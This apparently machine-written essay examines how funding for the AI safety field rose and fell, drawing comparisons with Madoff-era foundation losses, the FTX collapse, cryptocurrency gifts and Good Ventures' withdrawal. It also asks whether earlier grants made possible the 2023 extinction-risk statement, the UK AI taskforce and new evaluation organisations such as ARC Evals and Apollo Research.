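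The two largest, the Picower and JEHT foundations, together gave more than $50 million a year. Picower supported reproductive rights and unusually risky medical research, and JEHT supported criminal justice reform and human rights. Few other foundations funded such work. JEHT had no endowment and depended on yearly gifts from its founders, much as the Future Fund depended on Bankman-Fried. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) reported on their grantees four months later.

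| Charity | Money lost | Response by April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights First | About $1 million a year | Laid off 11 of 68 staff and planned to cut its budget by over 20% |
| American Civil Liberties Union | $1.5 million over four years | Cut 36 jobs, 10% of its national staff |
| Human Rights Watch | A $550,000 grant | Laid off 12 of 270 staff |
| Center for Reproductive Rights | About $600,000 a year | Cut its $10 million budget by 5% |
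| Jewish Outreach Institute | $200,000, or 15% of its budget | Laid off 1 of 12 staff and froze salaries |
| Equal Justice Initiative | $1.5 million over three years | Kept 20 active cases and could not afford 53 others |

The cuts came quickly, but the fraud did not cause all of them. The United States was in a deep recession, and Human Rights First had cut $800,000 from its budget the week before Madoff's admission. The American Civil Liberties Union lost about $375,000 a year, which could not have paid for the 36 jobs it cut. The clearest case of harm from the fraud is the Equal Justice Initiative's programme to challenge life sentences for people convicted of crimes they committed at 13 or 14. A JEHT grant would have covered 85% of the programme's budget, and the first payment was expected that December.

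Other funders helped, but only in part and for a short time. Four charities shared $1.2 million from an emergency appeal. The Vera Institute of Justice, which had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009, got $200,000 from another foundation. A specialist charity gave $75,000 each to four Parkinson's researchers whom Picower had supported, one of whom had been getting about $600,000 a year. JEHT's president, Robert Crane, doubted from the start that others would make up the whole loss, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme*. Two large foundations promised to help many of JEHT's grantees that year but made no commitment beyond it.

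These causes also lost their grantmakers in the collapse, as AI safety did. JEHT's 24 employees lost their jobs, and three surviving foundations hired a consultant to find out what JEHT's grantees needed. Grantees also had to worry about clawbacks, because the trustee for Madoff's victims sued the Picower family and its foundation for $5.1 billion.

Human Rights First shrank just when its chief executive, Elisa Massimino, saw a "great opportunity" to advise the new Obama administration on torture policy. AI safety groups were in a similar position in 2023, when governments wanted more advice and many groups had less money. The chance to advise the administration did not protect Human Rights First from layoffs, at least in the first four months. But no industry was competing to hire its staff, and no government was about to set up a new institute in its field, so the comparison probably overstates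 how much AI safety would suffer.

Some of the money came back, but too late for the people laid off in early 2009. The estate of Jeffry Picower, who had made far more from Madoff than he put in, agreed to return $7.2 billion to the victims. His widow, Barbara, used what remained to start a new foundation, JPB. By the end of 2012, four years after the fraud came to light, it had $1.1 billion, according to JTA's *Foundation headed by widow of Madoff's largest beneficiary grants $104 million* (2014).

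### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

AI safety had its own sudden gain in funding before FTX became a donor. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The institute valued the gift at $665 million, more than five times what the field's main donors gave in all of 2022, though selling so many tokens at once would have lowered their price.

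The institute announced a grant programme of $25 million over several years, starting with fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs. Under Holden Karnofsky's rule for using up a donor's money in 20 years, it could have spent about $53 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. If activity simply followed money, the institute would soon have become the field's biggest employer or grantmaker.

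The Future of Life Institute's most influential act after the gift was the pause letter of March 2023. It came 22 months later and cost little to write. The institute had already published an open letter on AI in 2015, before it had this money, and the timing of the 2023 letter followed the release of GPT-4. The gift may have paid for staff and publicity, but it did not determine when the campaign happened.

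The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also received about $20 million in cryptocurrency that spring. Most came from an anonymous donor who limited how much the institute could spend each year until 2025. Its leaders had concluded a few months earlier that their main research programme had largely failed, and they did not use the money to expand their research group. By 2024 the institute had turned mainly to policy and public communication.

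After May 2021, both organisations had enough money and no grantmakers holding them back, but they lacked research plans their leaders believed in and people to carry them out. Two organisations with strong-minded founders are a small sample, and splitting the same money among many groups might have produced growth sooner.

### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. In 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of causes, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not add new ones for the time being. The causes included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. It also stopped supporting several kinds of AI safety work, including some rationalist community-building.

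The Good Ventures withdrawal is in one respect a better test of the effect of money than the FTX collapse, because it affected some AI safety groups and spared others while they all worked in the same AI boom. But Good Ventures chose which groups to drop, and its reasons for dropping a group may also have made that group do worse. The total budget was not shrinking, and Moskovitz described the limit as the donors' time, energy and willingness to defend grants they did not believe in.

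At least one organisation changed its work quickly. Oliver Habryka wrote that his organisation, Lightcone, had largely stopped work on Lightspeed Grants because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything Lightcone did except the LessWrong forum. Lightspeed was one of the new grant schemes of 2023, and Habryka had meant it to attract more donors. The cut therefore also weakened an attempt to make the field less dependent on its largest donor.

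Other donors filled part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in its late 2024 round and gave over $19 million. One of its grant recommenders guessed that groups outside Good Ventures' scope could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others.

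Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025, when it reopened to work on digital minds and considered a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy. In 2026 Habryka set up Lightcone Commons, a shared grant round of $15 million to $25 million, with Moskovitz among its funders. A small field with one dominant donor can lose a line of work when the donor changes its mind, and regain it a year or two later when the donor changes its mind again. University scientists seldom face this, because programme managers at federal agencies usually cannot abandon a subject suddenly.

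### A sixfold rise in two years

By 2026 the problem was how to spend the money. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. The earlier figures for Open Philanthropy count different categories, so they aren't directly comparable with these.

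Activity has followed, but more slowly. Applications to MATS have grown much faster than the number of researchers it can place in jobs. In Stephen McAleese's list, the number of new organisations rose sharply in 2024 but fell back in the first nine months of 2025, though very new groups are easy to miss.

Funding per person is a rough measure of the imbalance. The main donors' grants in 2022 averaged about $290,000 for each of the 400 people in the field. McAleese counted 1,100 people in September 2025. If that number grew by a quarter over the following year, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving alone would average about $730,000 per person. Many of these people work for companies or governments and take no charitable money, so the figure for grantees is higher. Some grants cover several years, such as Epoch's $68 million over three years, and much of the money pays for computing. Even so,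 salaries could hardly absorb an increase this large in two years.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one that money would usually be granted a year later. He had often hired fewer people than planned, partly because he wanted recruits who could not only judge applications but also find gaps in the field, design an organisation to fill each one, and look for a founder.

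A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this. That fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't use this simple method if it worked. Muehlhauser answered that such groups might want other donors, might be waiting for a review that Coefficient's staff had no time to do soon, or might be able to use more money only in ways that fell below Coefficient's bar. The last reason means that the shortage of grantmakers depends partly on how high the bar is, because a donor willing to accept weaker projects could spend faster with the same staff.

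Both he and 80,000 Hours, in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, were also recruiting, and 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Their view still fits Open Philanthropy's shortage of grantmakers in 2023. After it began hiring that autumn, its AI giving grew very fast over the next two years. But the growth had other causes. Coefficient Giving credits rapid AI progress, which convinced its staff that powerful systems might arrive within a few years, and an expected wave of donations from people who became rich through AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the companies go public. Because much of the extra money is a result of progress in AI, it can't show what the same sum would have achieved without that progress.

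Larger grants let a small staff distribute more money, but they do little for beginners. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total and averaging about $43,000. The Resolution grant was as large as roughly 3,700 grants of that size, which students and independent researchers used to get. The fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund began with about $1 million. Its managers think organisations are now scarcer than money, and that many founders need a first grant of about $25,000 before a larger donor will consider them.

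## Did earlier philanthropy make the 2023 growth possible?

The strongest reply to the view that money mattered little is that grants can take years to have their main effect. A student whose doctorate a donor funds in 2017 may be advising a government in 2023, even if a different donor has since gone bankrupt. By November 2022 donors had spent many years funding people and organisations, so the AI safety field could get through one bad year, and officials and journalists who became interested in AI had experts to call. On this account, the growth of 2023 was partly a result of money that donors had given much earlier.

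### Accumulated and yearly funding

Suppose that donors give a field $40 million every year, and that the field loses a fifth of what earlier grants built each year, as people leave and research goes out of date. Let K be the field's capacity, measured in dollars of past grants that still do some good. Then

K₁ = (1 − d)K₀ + F

where K₀ is the capacity a year earlier, d is the share that the field loses in a year, and F is the year's new grants. With these numbers the capacity settles at $200 million, because the field then loses $40 million a year and gains the same amount. If grants fall by 30% for one year, to $28 million, capacity drops to 160 + 28 = $188 million, which is only 6% lower. If grants stay at $28 million for five years, it drops by 20%.

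| Share of capacity lost each year | Capacity before the cut | Fall after one year | Fall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 million | 3% | 12% |
| 20% | $200 million | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | $80 million | 15% | 29% |

Stopping donations for good would harm the field more than a 6% fall over one year would suggest.

Nobody has measured d for AI safety, and it probably isn't constant. A researcher keeps her training when a grant ends, but without a salary she will take another job within months. Accumulated funding therefore protects a field only if some new money arrives each year.

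FTX had supplied about 9% of the main donors' total AI safety funding by the end of 2022, compared with 27% of their grants in 2022 alone. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy has given about $336 million to AI safety in total, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $53 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $10 million. Subtracting their 2023 grants and adding the FTX Future Fund's $32 million leaves roughly $350 million by the end of 2022. The 9% is crude because it treats a dollar from 2016 as if it were still worth as much as a dollar from 2022.

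### Four explanations

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy claimed some of the credit. It wrote that it had supported organisations, researchers and policy experts on AI risk since 2015, and that many of them were "well-prepared" when politicians took up the subject. It thought that without its efforts, fewer people with AI experience could have helped and policymakers would have acted more slowly. It said its grantees had contributed to the extinction-risk statement, the UK summit, the US executive order on AI and a first dialogue on AI safety between American and Chinese scientists. In a scholarly chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff similarly argue that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for training, conferences and new organisations, and so put the field "at the forefront of AI" when the public noticed the technology.

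Open Philanthropy's list shows that its grantees were present at these events, but not what would have happened without them. Some people in the field also say it was badly prepared. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong asked why nobody had drawn up plans for persuading the wider public, and several people who replied agreed that the field had neglected this. One, who worked at an AI company, had expected opinion to shift gradually and wished the field had prepared more ambitious demands. Others replied that the field had done remarkably well, since it had organisations able to collect signatures from famous people.

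Critics accept much of Open Philanthropy's account of cause and effect but dislike the result. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argued on the blog Techdirt that effective altruism organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on an "AI Existential Risk" network, which then took over media coverage and regulation in 2023. The sum is about right, since McAleese's figures for the four main funds and for cryptocurrency gifts ($40 million) add up to about $470 million. Her claim that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's money is less reliable, because Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift of 2021 was far larger than the $10 million that Musk gave in 2015.

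David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge two years later. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, and cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence of one donor's influence. AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on the present-day effects of AI, complains more modestly that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources".

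The timing is a problem for the critics' account. Donors had given most of the half billion before ChatGPT came out, yet newspapers took little notice of extinction risk in those years, so the network evidently couldn't create public alarm by itself. ChatGPT didn't create alarm about extinction by itself either, because the first worries in the press were about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams.

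Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum often credit the 2023 growth more to two decades of argument than to grants. The best evidence for this view is the field's vocabulary. Campos and Schiff note that researchers and officials still use concepts such as "alignment" that early writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made common. Making those arguments took little money at first, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began with modest gifts from a few people. But Open Philanthropy later helped keep both institutes going, so the effects of the ideas and the money are hard to separate.

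Sceptics think that governments and companies would have acted anyway. Some of them point out on the same forums that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of hostile machines long ago, and that any company selling a chatbot has reasons to study what happens inside it. This argument explains companies' work on product safety better than their warnings about extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had been part of the AI safety field for years, so whatever Anthropic would have done anyway already reflects the field's influence.

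### The extinction-risk statement

The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on 30 May 2023, had started only in 2022. FTX gave it $6.5 million between May and September of that year, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy soon followed with $5.16 million in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists another $1.43 million in February 2023, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists $4.03 million in April, the month before the statement.

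Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the center's funds. By these figures, Open Philanthropy and FTX had together given $17.1 million by the time of the statement. FTX had given 38% of that, which the center could not be sure of keeping.

This history doesn't fit the idea of accumulated funding well. All $17.1 million arrived within twelve months of the first FTX payment, and the center survived because another donor had money available at the right moment. If that donor had been slower, the center might have had to lay off staff in the spring of 2023. The statement's success did not make the center's funding secure either. In October 2023 it received $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy (2023) described as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of running costs.

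Plans and acquaintances had built up over a longer time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, later wrote that he had shifted much of his time from technical research to outreach during 2022, before ChatGPT, because he expected a surge of interest. He thought Google would soon see language models as a threat to its search engine, and he had met well-connected people who were growing anxious about AI. The company heads who signed had also known the field for years. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

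Money explains the scientists' signatures less well. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, had received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, but it also listed $10 million from Google since 2016. Geoffrey Hinton had just left his job at Google, and said the models themselves had changed his mind.

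Without the Center for AI Safety, the public would still have heard a lot about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, because the pause letter had already appeared and Hinton's resignation was front-page news. The Future of Life Institute, which did not need FTX's money, could have organised another letter. But its first had demanded a six-month halt, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were unlikely to support. The center's one-sentence statement made no specific demand, so all three could sign it. Someone else would probably have issued a similar warning, but perhaps without those signatures, which were the reason politicians had to respond.

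### The UK taskforce and summit

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the UK. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, also write that ChatGPT made people doubt whether the country's light-touch approach was enough. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Tallinn's fund has supported, so they had some reason to credit the field rather than ChatGPT.

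A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had been the prime minister's representative for it, explained the decision to MPs (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said, without mentioning any campaign, that powerful systems had surprised their own creators, that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that the models of 2024 would cost 10 to 100 times as much.

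The extinction-risk statement came too late to explain the taskforce, and its part in what followed is unclear. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the present institute to that meeting. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak asked the three why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But TIME also puts the meeting about three weeks before his speech of 12 June, and so about a week before the statement came out. Either Sunak had seen the statement early, or TIME's two sources on the meeting combined two separate memories.

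Alarm at ChatGPT doesn't explain why the British government concentrated on catastrophe, since officials had spent years on other questions. A House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London as early as 2018, but the subject was to be ethical uses of AI, and the committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were unrealistic. In July 2022 the government published a paper telling regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The 2021 national AI strategy did include proposals for future work on catastrophic risks, but in a section at the end.

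Charitable money had a clearer effect on who did the work. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that its government department had about 1,500 civil servants in June, but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's new team had more than 50 years of such experience between them. It listed their past workplaces as the companies DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to each of the last three.

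Byline Times treated such links as a sign of undue influence. It reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruism bodies and had helped Mila obtain its grant. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, was working at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

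The AI safety field had real links to the taskforce but did not run it. Bengio and Christiano were two of the seven members of its first advisory board. Of the others, three came from national security, one was a senior doctor and one was Clifford. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names nine partner organisations, and only three of them, ARC Evals, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, were AI safety groups funded mainly by the field's donors until then. The others included cybersecurity and biosecurity firms.

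Technology investors supplied connections too. TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, and two of DeepMind's founders had invested in his company. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined the taskforce. Officials would have known people like these without any help from philanthropy.

Without the groups that donors had built, the government would very likely still have set up some body and perhaps held a summit. But it would have hired more slowly, or relied more on DeepMind and Microsoft, and it might have spent more of its effort on fraud, bias and misinformation. Pay is one reason to expect slower hiring. The New York Times reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. People who already cared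 about catastrophic risk were the most likely to accept lower pay.

Even a modest influence here would have mattered a lot, because the institute now has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money. By Weiss-Blatt's count, effective altruism donors had spent close to that much in total on AI risk by the end of 2023.

### The new evaluation organisations

ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It checked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain money and keep itself running.

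This work had very little funding. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's grant data, lists $265,000 for the parent organisation in March 2022, and its *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists $1.25 million over two years. Together, the grants are less than half a percent of what Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety. The Alignment Research Center had set its FTX grant aside, so the grant paid for little of the work. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $325,000 for the evaluation team.

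The work also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly with its own staff but also with a few outside contractors. OpenAI therefore wanted some outside testing before it knew how popular a chatbot could be.

Earlier philanthropy probably did make the difference here. Without ARC Evals, OpenAI and the UK taskforce could have hired security firms such as Trail of Bits, which the taskforce used anyway. Those firms would have tested whether a model could help a hacker, because customers pay for that. But in 2022 hardly any customers were paying to find out whether a model could escape its owner's control, so commercial firms had little reason to invent a test for it. Somebody would probably have invented one eventually, perhaps inside an AI company, but that company would then have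 been checking its own product.

Apollo Research, a London group that looks for signs of deception in AI models, by contrast depended on new money. It started in 2023 and received $882,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. Earlier grants may have funded its staff's training, but not their salaries at Apollo. If Tallinn had cut his giving in 2023 instead of raising it, Apollo might have started later or not at all, regardless of how much donors had already spent on the field.

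### Donors and the AI boom

The same donors may also have helped cause the boom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. People in the field have long argued about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff use an imaginary researcher, Alice, to explain why a grant's effect is difficult to judge. The effect of her grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so if ten other teams were about to find the same result, the grant achieved little.

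Critics of the OpenAI grant say it helped the company succeed and so hastened dangerous AI. Its defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in how the company treated safety. The defenders are probably right about the money, since OpenAI's founding donors had announced $1 billion. Their argument is weaker for staff, because Christiano and Amodei each led safety work at OpenAI, and its alignment researchers helped tune the models behind ChatGPT to follow instructions.

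If that work brought ChatGPT forward by even a few months, part of the growth that people credit to AI progress came from the field's own earlier efforts. Nobody can say how much earlier it came, if at all, because Google and others were building similar chatbots and might have released one soon afterwards.
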